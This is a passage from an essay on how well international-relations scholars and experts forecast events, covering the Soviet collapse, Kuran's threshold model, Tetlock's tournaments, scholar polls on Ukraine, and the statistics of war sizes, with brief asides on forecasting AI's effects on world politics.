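Collins reasoned from geography and resources. States with more people and wealth than their rivals tend to expand, and so do states at the edge of a region, because they have fewer directions to defend. A state that expands far enough loses the advantage of being at the edge, because it then has enemies on several sides and distant territory to control. The Soviet Union had more borders to guard than the West, especially after China turned hostile, and fewer resources to guard them with. Collins later combined this argument with a theory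 of revolution, in which military costs cause a fiscal crisis, the elite splits over how to respond, and opponents mobilize.

Collins was right that the Soviet empire was past its peak and that the cost of holding it would help break it. He deserves credit because he published his reasoning beforehand and based it on a general theory. He was much less accurate about timing, since he expected the decline to take decades. His geopolitical principles also didn't imply that a reforming party leader would start the process or that the army would largely stand aside. Sanderson accepted that Collins had predicted the collapse but thought his success might be luck.

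Luck is hard to rule out when so many people write about the future. Suppose 200 writers each make a different bold prediction, each with an independent 2% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Readers will remember the successful writers and forget the rest. The best way to avoid mistaking luck for foresight is to check whether the event happened for the reason the forecaster gave, and several famous forecasts fail this test.

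The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in 1970 whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and expected a war with China to destroy it. Hélène Carrère d'Encausse suggested in 1978 that it might split along the borders of its republics, which it did. Kramer explains that she expected the pressure to come from the growing Muslim population of Central Asia, but the Central Asian governments staunchly supported the union and Ukraine played the decisive part. Singer published a scenario in 1986 in which the Cold War wound down abruptly in 1988. He was almost right about the date, but his scenario began with the downing of an aircraft and an American nuclear strike on an East German city.

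The political scientist John Mueller did better in a March 1986 paper, which said that the Soviet Union had considerable incentives to give up on world revolution and that this could eventually end the Cold War. Ray and Russett quote the paper with admiration but concede that it owed more to wisdom and a practical sense of costs and benefits than to any explicit theory. The forecast is therefore better evidence for Mueller's judgment than for IR theory.

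### How hidden discontent produces surprise

Economist Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) offers a reason why even a well-informed observer may fail to foresee a revolution, starting from the fact that people who dislike their government often hide it. His examples are the revolutions in France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. Speaking in Switzerland at the start of 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before the revolution came. The CIA described Iran as an island of stability 16 months before its monarchy fell. Even Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah could be toppled, and in December 1978 Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

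In the model, each person chooses which side to support in public. Two things matter to them: how others will treat them, and how much it bothers them to lie about what they think. They ignore the effect on the country, since one person's choice hardly changes it. A person supports the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here S is the share of people a person expects to support the opposition, and x is that person's private opinion, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition). F is the social reward for siding with the opposition and f is the reward for siding with the government, and each grows with the size of that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S rises, the left side of the formula grows and the right side shrinks, so each person has a threshold, a level of expected opposition at which they switch to the opposition. People who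 hate the government have low thresholds because they lose more of that satisfaction when they pretend to support it.

Each person in a hypothetical town of ten has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person will join.

| Thresholds of the ten people | Number who end up protesting |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
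| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 |

In the top row, one person protests whatever the others do. Everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters, so no one joins and the town looks calm. In the middle row, one person has become slightly braver and will join a single protester. That makes two, which brings in the person waiting for two, and so on until all ten are protesting, although the other nine feel exactly as they did before. In the bottom row, the same person has become braver, but one neighbor is a little more cautious than in the middle row, and the protest stops at two.

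A visitor could not have told these towns apart beforehand. Asking people would not have helped much, because someone who hides an opinion from the police will probably hide it from a pollster too. After the revolution, people feel free to describe their grievances, and the revolution looks inevitable. Kuran points out that a writer can then use those grievances to support almost any social theory.

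*Now out of Never* (1991) applies Kuran's model to Eastern Europe, where people had hidden their antipathy to the regimes and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. The model fits the speed of the revolutions of 1989 well. Once it was clear that Soviet tanks would not come, protest became safer in every country at once, and people needed to see fewer others protesting before they would join. The model is less useful for explaining why Gorbachev allowed this, because the Soviet retreat depended on choices by a few leaders in Moscow.

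The model is also difficult to test because researchers usually learn people's thresholds only after those people have acted. A secret ballot is a partial exception because it lets people express a private opinion safely. A forecaster might therefore have learned more from the Soviet elections of 1989 than from the lack of public protest in earlier years. Even then, the forecaster could reasonably have said only that the regime was vulnerable to sudden collapse, without giving a date.

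### What realists forecast next

Two leading realists soon made predictions about the world after the Cold War, and there has now been time to compare them with events.

In "Back to the Future", published in the summer of 1990, Mearsheimer argued that Europe would become more dangerous. In his view, the long peace had rested on the division of power between two roughly equal superpowers and on nuclear weapons. If the superpowers withdrew, Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others would again have to worry about one another, and major crises and wars would become more likely. He doubted the European Community would hold together well without a Soviet threat. To reduce the danger, he recommended a careful, limited spread of nuclear weapons, including to Germany.

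The forecast has a mixed record. War returned to Europe, in Yugoslavia in the 1990s and then in Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2014 and on a far larger scale in 2022. But the countries of western Europe have not become military rivals again, and the European Community grew into a larger and more closely integrated European Union. Mearsheimer can fairly reply that his condition was never met, because the Soviet Union left but tens of thousands of American troops stayed. His prediction that war would become more likely looks better than his account of who would fight and why. In 1993 he argued more specifically that Ukraine should keep the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory because it could not otherwise deter Russia. Ukraine gave them up, and his warning now looks prescient.

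Waltz's forecast in "The Emerging Structure of International Politics" (1993) has been less accurate so far. He argued that countries with the resources of a great power nearly always become great powers, usually soon, and that it is hard for them to keep refusing. He therefore expected Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons as their wartime inhibitions faded. He also thought NATO would last only some years. As of 2026, neither country has nuclear weapons, and NATO grew from 16 members to 32 by 2024.

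How much this counts against Waltz depends on how likely he thought the two countries were to build nuclear weapons, and he gave no probability or deadline. Suppose he meant that each had a 5% chance of building a bomb in any given year. If the two countries' chances are independent, the probability that neither would have done so after 33 years is 0.95⁶⁶, or about 3%, and the forecast would look very poor. If he meant 2% a year, the probability is about 26%, and the outcome is not very surprising. His defenders can add that both countries still rely on American protection and might reconsider if it disappeared. That is plausible, but it implies that a rich state protected by an ally can go more than thirty years without building weapons it has the resources to build. Anyone who now argues that every rich state will have to build its own frontier AI should consider whether alliances could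 have the same effect.

### What a single case can settle

The end of the Cold War refutes the claim that a great power never gives up an empire without a major war, but few theorists had put it that strongly. One example doesn't refute a theory that only made peaceful retreat unlikely. If such a retreat had a 5% chance under theory A and a 20% chance under theory B, the outcome should multiply the odds in favor of B by four. That is a substantial shift, but someone with good reasons to trust A before 1989 could still prefer it. The calculation also requires probabilities that nobody wrote down at the time. Kenneth Oye, whom Ray and Russett quote, went further, saying that realism is too loosely specified for this or any other sequence of events to test it.

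The case also can't show how often IR scholars are wrong, since people chose to study it because it was a surprise. Someone who predicted every January from 1950 onward that the Cold War would last another year would have been right about forty times and then badly wrong. Studying only that failure would leave out the forty correct forecasts, though a simple success rate would hide how much the failure mattered. Measuring ordinary accuracy requires a large set of forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known, such as the long-range expert predictions that Tetlock began scoring in this period. The number of scholars who missed the end of the Cold War is also weak evidence, because they read the same journals, relied on the same poor information and faced similar career pressures, which made their mistakes far from independent.

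More evidence has not settled which theory explains the end of the Cold War. Deudney and Ikenberry wrote that by 2011 scholars knew vastly more than before but were no closer to overall agreement, partly because they disagreed about which events most needed explaining. Wohlforth (2011), in *No one loves a realist explanation*, found that realist explanations had stood up well to new evidence, even though almost all other scholars writing on the subject rejected or denounced them. He was reviewing his own work, so readers may want to discount this finding somewhat. Robert English, in an earlier reply to Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks, had accused them of favoring material causes and neglecting the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev.

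Wohlforth (1998) identified part of the problem in an earlier review, *Reality Check*. Scholars rarely say what evidence their explanation would lead them to expect, so each new batch of documents can seem to support everyone. He compared studying the end of the Cold War to meteorology, where scientists study an extreme storm in detail to improve their models and learn how far ahead such storms can be forecast. A single case can provide many smaller tests, and Wohlforth wanted the rival camps to commit to predictions before the archives released more documents. If economic decline drove the Soviet retreat, for example, records of Politburo meetings should show leaders worrying about costs before they changed their minds about the West. If new ideas drove it, reformers should have argued for retreat even when money was not the issue.

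## How accurate experts and scholars have been when their forecasts were scored

Philip Tetlock started collecting experts' forecasts in the mid-1980s to find out how often they were right, and other researchers have since run their own tournaments and polls.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and the chimpanzee

Tetlock published his results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts, according to Wicken and Beadle (2024) in *Norske eksperters prediksjoner om krigen i Ukraina* ("Norwegian experts' predictions about the war in Ukraine"). Jason Collins explains in his notes *Expert Political judgment* that experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground, hold its position or gain ground at the next election. The total of 82,361 probably counts the points for each outcome as a separate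 forecast, since *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, reports about 28,000 predictions.

The experts were badly overconfident. When they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. The Brier score punishes this heavily. Someone who always says 90% and is right 70% of the time will average

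0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25,

no better than always saying 50%. With exactly the same knowledge, an expert who said 70% would have scored 0.21. Simple rules also did better than the experts. An algorithm that assumed the recent past would continue beat them, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them easily, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and try to explain everything with it, and foxes, who know many small things, distrust grand ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better, and their lead was largest on long-range questions within their own field, according to a preface by Tetlock that Collins (2018) quotes in *Opposing biases*. Tetlock adds that hedgehogs were not always the worst forecasters.

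This is awkward for IR theory, because a scholar who explains most of world politics by anarchy, or by trade, is a hedgehog almost by definition. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) reports a defense of hedgehogs by the economist John Cochrane, who argued that nobody does well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock collected, but that hedgehogs do very well at conditional ones, such as what a big stimulus would do to GDP. Ray and Russett also thought IR theories should supply conditional forecasts. Cochrane could be right, but his claim remains untested, because Tetlock did not test such forecasts.

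Most people know the book for the claim that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The chimp stood for random guessing, as Tetlock and Gardner explain in *how to see the future and know it when you see it*. They did write in *Superforecasting* that the average expert was roughly as accurate as the chimp, but that average combined one group that failed to beat random guessing with another that beat it modestly, according to a passage quoted in Life Itself's *notes on tetlock and gardners superforecasting*. Tetlock and colleagues have since denied more firmly that the book showed experts to be no better than chimps. They say it showed that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

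The choice of questions also held the experts' scores down. Wicken and Beadle point out that Tetlock wanted questions of medium difficulty, which in practice meant leaving out events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Such a test gives experts no credit for knowing that Norway will not invade Sweden. During the Brexit campaign, the British politician Michael Gove cited Tetlock's book as a reason to doubt experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock calls this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" and says that ignoring experts completely is dangerous.

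### Two later tournaments

In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence community launched a series of much larger tournaments. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, took part until 2015 and beat every other competitor, including intelligence staff with access to classified information. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of research on forecasting, reports that untrained forecasters of geopolitical events were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and that an hour of training raised this to 41%. Groups usually did better than individuals. Working professionals were more accurate than undergraduates, but neither a PhD nor expertise in the relevant region improved accuracy further.

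The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) ran its own forecasting tournament from 2017 to 2020, with questions such as whether Russian military aircraft would violate Norwegian airspace within the next year. *FFI's forecasting tournament* (FFI, 2022) reports a full dataset of 240 questions and 465,673 predictions from 1,375 people, including about 150,000 predictions from 267 experts. Wicken and Beadle call the result just as discouraging as Tetlock's, because the experts scored no better than random guessing or the other participants.

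However, the Norwegian experts gave the highest probability to the right outcome 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They evidently knew something, but overconfidence probably wiped out the benefit, as in the arithmetic above.

FFI's participants as a whole were also much less accurate than the Good Judgment Project's, mostly because the two tournaments had different rules. The American forecasters had training, worked in teams and could revise their answers every day until a question closed, while the Norwegians worked alone and had one week to answer. When FFI compared forecasts made at the same point, the best forecasters in the two tournaments were about equally accurate, which made FFI wonder whether there is an upper limit to how well anyone can predict politics. FFI considers its rules closer to defense planning, where officials have to commit to a view years ahead.

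The Norwegian data only partly support the claim that foxes forecast better. People who scored as foxes on a general test of thinking style were no more accurate. But when FFI asked participants how they had arrived at their answers, those who described hedgehog-like approaches tended to be less accurate. If this result holds up, theorists may be able to improve their forecasts by changing their method, which is easier than changing their temperament.

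### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Nearly all of these questions resolved within a few years, but people often want to know what AI will do to world politics over decades. Tetlock had also asked some of his forecasters to predict 25 years ahead, and in 2022 he and his colleagues could score those predictions.

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated, for each of 21 possible nuclear powers, the chance that it would openly declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock chose these subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, because both change slowly and have partly known causes. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Borders changed in nine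 of the 40 cases, including Sudan, Russia-Georgia and Russia-Ukraine.

| Subject and forecasters | Brier score | Score for always giving the overall frequency | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Proliferation, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

The third column is the baseline, the score someone would get by forecasting the overall frequency of such changes every time. Nobody could have known that frequency in 1988 or 1997, so the baseline is demanding. It differs slightly between the top two rows because some people skipped questions. The last column is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the baseline. Everyone beat the baseline, but only the proliferation specialists did clearly better than their colleagues.

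Proliferation specialists were better than other forecasters at distinguishing countries that would build a bomb from those that wouldn't. When specialists put the chance of a bomb above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They also missed fewer of the countries that did build one. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger, since it makes their profession look important, but they overestimated it less than the others did. On borders, the same error rate was about equal, at 24% for specialists and 27% for everyone else.

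Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science is better for nuclear proliferation than for border changes. Engineers know what it takes to build a bomb more precisely than anyone knows what it takes to move a border. Tetlock and colleagues think forecasters might match most of the specialists' performance by asking a handful of questions: whether the country has an active weapons program, whether it fears for its existence, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or rewards could make it stop. A forecaster who asked about allies in 1993 would have had a good reason to doubt Waltz's prediction that Germany and Japan would go nuclear. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, adds that outsiders overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb, while a border dispute takes less technical knowledge to follow. Both explanations are plausible,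 but Poast and Tetlock's team offered them after seeing the results.

The samples were small. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists, and nine counted as border specialists. The probability scale was also coarse. It ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and Tetlock told forecasters to round down to zero if that was closer. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and a forecaster who saw a 4% risk gave the same answer as one who saw practically none. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

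Sceptics can also object that Tetlock skewed the result by asking easy questions in a calm period, and he and his colleagues accept much of this. But easy questions can't explain the whole result, because the specialists kept their advantage when the researchers looked only at the three countries that did go nuclear, and when they added hard cases such as Iran, Iraq and Libya.

Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods. The proliferation specialists' score worsened from 0.02 for forecasts five years ahead to 0.05 for those 25 years ahead. Errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about proliferation. Extending the trend suggests that forecasts about borders would be no better than a coin toss soon after fifty years, but this projection deserves little weight because it relies on a curve fitted to three points.

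Many people also failed to raise their estimates enough for longer periods. If a risk is constant and each period is independent, the chance that the event happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ,

where f is the chance in one period. A 20% risk over five years therefore becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more went up by less than this, and the proliferation specialists came closest to it.

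Another question from 1997 shows how much a good record can depend on a single outcome. Specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. The outcome also doesn't prove that the specialists were right about the risk. Even if the true risk had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear attack.

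Poast also objects that these questions required a plain probability, whereas a good theory makes conditional forecasts. He considers Mearsheimer's 1990 forecast about Europe quite accurate because it was conditional on NATO dissolving, which never happened. This is too generous, since a forecast is untested if its condition is never met.

### Comparing realists, liberals and constructivists

The tournaments provide little evidence about which school of IR forecasts best. The most relevant result is from *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock placed his experts on a scale from realist to institutionalist, based on how central they thought power was in foreign affairs, and fp21 reports that the moderates were the most accurate. Among the 34 forecasters of 1997, those who expected power politics to continue saw less risk of nuclear war than those who expected it to become irrelevant. Their lower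 estimates are weak evidence for a realist outlook, because in a period without nuclear war anyone who gave low numbers would have done well, whatever their reasons.

Polls of scholars allow a more direct comparison. The Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) Project at the College of William & Mary regularly surveys IR scholars. From February 24 to 27, 2014, it asked whether Russian military forces would intervene in response to the political crisis in Ukraine. Only 14% of 905 scholars said yes. Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol, in Crimea, on February 28.

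Good Authority, a political science publication, published a breakdown of the answers. Scholars who did not identify with any school were somewhat more likely to be right, with realists close behind. Liberals and constructivists did poorly. Liberals tended to answer no, while many constructivists said they didn't know. In a regression that accounted for several characteristics at once, liberals were still significantly less likely to have predicted the intervention, as were scholars at the 25 top-ranked institutions.

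Among liberals and constructivists, 15% of the 87 who studied international law and institutions were correct, compared with 7% of the 150 who didn't. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that liberals trusted law and institutions too much. Good Authority tentatively suggests that a school of thought misleads people most outside their own specialty. Liberals and constructivists who studied neither security, Russia, nor international law and organizations did worst, with 5% of 87 correct.

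The 15% and the 7% come to only about 13 and 10 people, so a few different answers would have changed the comparison. A single question is also a poor test of a school, since people who expect military intervention in every crisis would have been right in February 2014. To show that realists forecast better, the TRIP Project would need to ask many questions, including plenty on which the pessimistic answer was wrong.

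Good Authority said the top institutions' poor results were consistent with Tetlock's finding that famous experts are less accurate. But Tetlock has since told the Norwegian researchers that a few individuals produced the correlation between fame and lower accuracy, and FFI's tournament did not reproduce it.

Scholars did better in some other TRIP polls. In 2015 most expected Greece to keep the euro, and it did. Most also expected the United States to keep giving Egypt military aid, and it did. Donovan (2019), in *Scholarly (Over)confidence and Global Predictions*, presents these as part of an impressive and overlooked record. However, someone who always predicted no change would also have got both right.

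Whether a forecast in the project's polls counts as correct can also depend on who scores it. In 2015, 64% of scholars believed that Iran would fully honor the inspection terms of its nuclear agreement. Scanlon (2019), in *A Look Back at Past Predictions*, listed this among the scholars' mistakes because Iran had refused to let inspectors into some military sites. Four months later, Donovan listed it among their successes on the project's blog because inspectors maintained that Iran was complying. Neither judgment is unreasonable, since the poll included no definition of full compliance.

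Donovan also found that scholars were confident whatever they predicted. When asked about the chance of war between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea within ten years, 10 of the 11 scholars who saw no chance were more confident than not, as were 9 of the 10 who rated it above eight out of ten. At least one group must be badly wrong, and probably both are.

### The invasion of 2022

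The TRIP Project asked about Ukraine again in a poll that opened on December 16, 2021, as Russian troops gathered near the border. It asked whether Russia would, within a year, use military force against Ukrainian forces or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Of 362 scholars, 56% said yes, 20% said no and the rest did not know. Specialists on the region answered much the same way, with 36 of 60 (60%) saying yes.

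This was much better than the 14% of 2014, but the question did not ask about a full-scale invasion, so a limited operation in the east would have made "yes" correct. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* makes this point and argues that the specialists were well behind two *Washington Post* reporters, who on December 3 had described American intelligence about a planned offensive with 175,000 troops. The criticism is reasonable but goes slightly too far in reading the result as odds of 60 to 40, because the share of specialists who answered yes isn't a probability. If every specialist had thought the chance was 60%, all of them would have said yes.

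Most of the experts who published a view on whether Russia would launch a full invasion of Ukraine thought it unlikely. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of what they wrote, finds that they generally weighed costs and benefits and concluded that President Putin would not attack, because a long war, heavy sanctions and isolation would weaken his regime. They were right that war would harm Russia, but they underestimated how willing its government had become to take risks and how badly it would misjudge Ukraine and the West. The survey, written by scholars who had also expected no invasion, does not attribute the error to cost-benefit reasoning as such. Experts had plenty of evidence of the harm war would do, but little evidence that Moscow would misjudge it.

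Analysts use the same reasoning about AI when they say, for example, that nuclear weapons would deter a preventive war against a rival's AI program. They may well be right about the damage such a war would do. But the experience of 2022 suggests that knowing the likely damage is not enough to forecast what a government will do, especially when a few people make the decision and their advisers are afraid to contradict them.

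### Norwegian media statements and Yan Xuetong's scorecard

Experts rarely choose to enter forecasting tournaments. When they talk to journalists, they pick the subjects they feel sure about and use words such as "probably". Wicken and Beadle wanted to score predictions made in this way. They searched media coverage from June 2021 to June 2023 for predictions by the ten experts whom Norwegian media cited most often on the war in Ukraine, and found 173 that were clear enough to check. They counted a phrase that readers generally take to mean more than 60% as a prediction that the event would happen, and one that suggests less than 40% as a prediction that it would not. "Possible" received half a point regardless of the outcome.

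The experts were right 81% of the time, far better than in any tournament, but only 48% of the time on the invasion and its first week. Two of the ten had said that Russia would invade, two had called it possible, and six had thought it unlikely. Those who missed the invasion were right 86% of the time about the rest of the war, compared with 90% for those who got it right, so getting the invasion right was a poor guide to who would forecast well afterwards.

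Wicken and Beadle then calculated that a person who always predicted no change would have scored 80% on the 142 predictions where such a rule made sense. Many of the experts' statements concerned very unlikely events. They correctly said that Russia would not use nuclear weapons, attack a NATO country or overthrow its president, but almost anybody would have been right about these. On GJ Open, a public forecasting site, ordinary participants did at least as well on these subjects.

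The experts also mostly avoided claims that could be checked. One of them, Tormod Heier, made more than 250 statements about the future of the war, but only 12 were definite enough to score. Some vagueness is honest, because an expert may want to describe what could happen without claiming to know what will. But the 81% still covers only a small and probably untypical part of what the public heard.

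Yan Xuetong judged 82.3% of his own predictions correct. He made them in *Inertia of History*, a 2013 book about China and the world in 2023, and reviewed them at a seminar in January 2024. The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong* gives his account in English. The book contained 298 predictions, two of which could not be judged for lack of data. Yan counted 243.5 of the other 296 as correct. He gave himself half credit for predicting that China and the United States would have the most internet users, because India overtook the United States.

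Yan deserves some credit for writing his predictions down, looking ten years ahead instead of a few weeks, and describing his failures frankly. He had overestimated China's growth, which he attributes partly to national pride. He had also expected China's neighbors to draw closer to it as it grew stronger, but several moved toward the United States instead. Many of the misses came in 2022 and 2023, when the forecasts were oldest. He did best on the relative strength of the great powers. He says this is because that strength changes slowly.

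But Yan scored his own forecasts, and he compared the result with fixed standards, treating anything above 65% as proof of sound methods. He notes that mainstream predictions tend to come true because they describe the most likely outcome, and that correct forecasts of unlikely events are worth more. Yet he doesn't estimate how many of the 296 forecasts a well-read person would have got right in 2013 by assuming that existing trends would continue. He also advises forecasters to rely on realism for the next decade and avoid liberalism and constructivism, but his score can't support this advice because no liberal or constructivist answered the same questions.

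A simple calculation shows how much the mix of questions matters. Suppose a forecaster is right on 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If s is the share of easy questions,

total = 0.95s + 0.50(1 − s).

The same forecaster scores about 82% when 70% of the questions are easy and 59% when 20% are, so scores can differ widely without any difference in ability. This is why the Norwegian experts can look excellent in the newspapers and ordinary in a tournament, and why Yan's 82% can't be compared with either result.

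### Which AI questions resemble the ones experts answered well

The best evidence of long-range forecasting skill comes from proliferation, a slow-moving subject with known causes, and some questions about AI and world politics are similar. One is which countries will be able to manufacture the most advanced chips in 2035. There are few candidates, the factories take years to build, and a small number of suppliers and governments can help or obstruct them. People who know the industry could plausibly beat IR generalists, much as proliferation specialists beat other forecasters. Whether China will blockade Taiwan by 2035 is more like the border questions because it depends heavily on what a few leaders decide. The record gives little reason to think that a specialist will forecast it better than a well-informed outsider.

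The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, however. Proliferation specialists in 1997 had half a century of cases to learn from, including countries that had tried to build a bomb and given up, but there are no past cases of a country acquiring AGI. Tetlock also chose subjects in which fewer than a quarter of cases would change over 25 years. AI changes faster than that, and if it speeds up engineering generally, even chip manufacturing may begin to change quickly. Forecasters whose skill depends on stable causes would then lose their advantage just when governments most wanted it.

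Tetlock says that people tend to expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. Someone forecasting AI and world politics therefore has reason to start close to the no-change baseline for next year and move much further from it for 2045. This tendency doesn't show which direction to move in, and knowing about it doesn't help with predictions that are too vague to score. Tetlock mentions one such prediction as something to monitor, Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever dominates AI this century will dominate the world. It can't be scored until someone defines what dominating the world means.

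Forecasts of rare disasters need a different scoring rule. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a war over AI in the next ten years at 1%, and another puts it at 10%. If there is no war, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0001 and 0.01, both excellent. If there is one, the scores are 0.98 and 0.81, so the two look almost equally bad. For such cases, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) when an event that was given probability p happens. Lower is still better, and if war broke out, the forecaster who said 1% would score 4.6 and the one who said 10% would score 2.3. A government that uses forecasts to avoid catastrophe should probably prefer this rule, because it heavily penalizes dismissing a real danger.

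## Statistics on the size and frequency of wars

Someone estimating the chance of a war over AI might start from the base rate of large wars. That rate depends on whether the risk fell after the Second World War. If it did, the decades since then are the right comparison. Otherwise, the base rate should include both world wars and will be much higher.

### The long peace and its explanations

In 1986 Gaddis gave the period since 1945 its usual name, the "long peace". *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, recounts his astonishment that the United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other directly, even though he described four decades of devastating limited wars. John Mueller, whose 1986 paper on the Cold War held up well, argued that people had gradually come to see war as a stupid way to settle disputes. The psychologist Steven Pinker went furthest, reporting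 in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that every form of violence he could measure had declined, from homicide to war between states.

Many of the proposed causes come from liberal theory. *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (Reiter 2020) lists democracy, trade and international organizations, a trio that goes back to Immanuel Kant, and adds mediation by outside powers. Pinker also credits strong states that keep order at home. Spagat and colleagues mention UN peacekeeping and the end of the colonial empires, and other writers credit nuclear weapons.

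Sceptics of a trend toward peace think the recent period of relative peace may be luck. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, associates liberalism with belief in a real trend toward peace, and realism with the view that the risk of war has not changed. The argument is therefore partly about whether liberalism or realism better describes the last two centuries.

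### Heavy tails

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, founded the statistical study of war. Using data on wars from 1820 to 1945, he claimed that new wars begin at random, with the same chance every year however long peace has lasted. He also claimed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which extreme events are rare but still account for most of the total.

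Human heights vary far less than the sizes of wars, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that heights varied the way war sizes do. If the average height stayed the same, about 180 million Americans would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring these people in random order could go a long time without meeting a giant and wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

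For wars above a minimum size, the power law gives the chance that a war kills at least x soldiers:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/xmin)^−(α−1)

Here xmin is the minimum size and α determines how quickly large wars become rare. Clauset fitted the formula to 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset, which most researchers in this debate use. The best fit was α = 1.53 and xmin = 7,061 battle deaths, a size that 51 of the wars reached. The dataset records 16,634,907 battle deaths for the Second World War, so

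P = (16,634,907/7,061)^−0.53 ≈ 0.016.

The chance that a war reaches a given number of deaths falls by about 70% with each tenfold increase in that number, whether from 10,000 to 100,000 or from one million to ten million. A war that has killed 7,061 soldiers therefore has about a 1 in 61 chance of becoming as deadly as the Second World War.

About 28 wars of at least the minimum size began per century, so the chance that at least one war in a century reaches the larger size is 1 − (1 − 0.0163)²⁸, or 37%. This estimate depends heavily on α, which has a margin of error of 0.07.

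| α | Chance that one such war reaches the size of the Second World War | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 1.53 | 1.6% | 37% |
| 1.60 | 0.9% | 23% |

Clauset allows for this uncertainty by refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data, and gets a probability of 43% per century, or one such war every 161 years on average. That estimate still depends on the power law being the right curve. Other heavy-tailed curves fit the known wars about as well but give different probabilities for wars larger than any yet fought.

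### Tests that find no change

Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which puts it in the top quarter of the 95 wars studied. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could produce such a lull, Clauset kept every war's starting date and gave each war a size drawn at random from the actual sizes. In 62% of these simulated histories, there was a period at least as long and at least as peaceful as the postwar one.

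That 62% is the chance of a lull somewhere in the two centuries. A test of the years after 1940 alone gives the sceptics less support. If 24 large wars fell at random across the 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 is about 10%. That still misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and people singled out the long peace because it was peaceful, rather than choosing the period in advance.

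Clauset also ran the simulation forward, assuming that large wars would keep starting at the postwar rate. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance. Even if no large war had begun after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. Clauset says in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that a model with information about who was fighting, where and why might make the difference clear sooner. The test doesn't rule out a modest fall in risk since 1945, but a dramatic fall should have been detectable by now.

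*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) used a much longer record of 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths, including civilians. Ancient death tolls are unreliable. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but the true number could be a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated the analysis many times with different estimates and with some of the conflicts removed, and the shape of the distribution's tail barely changed.

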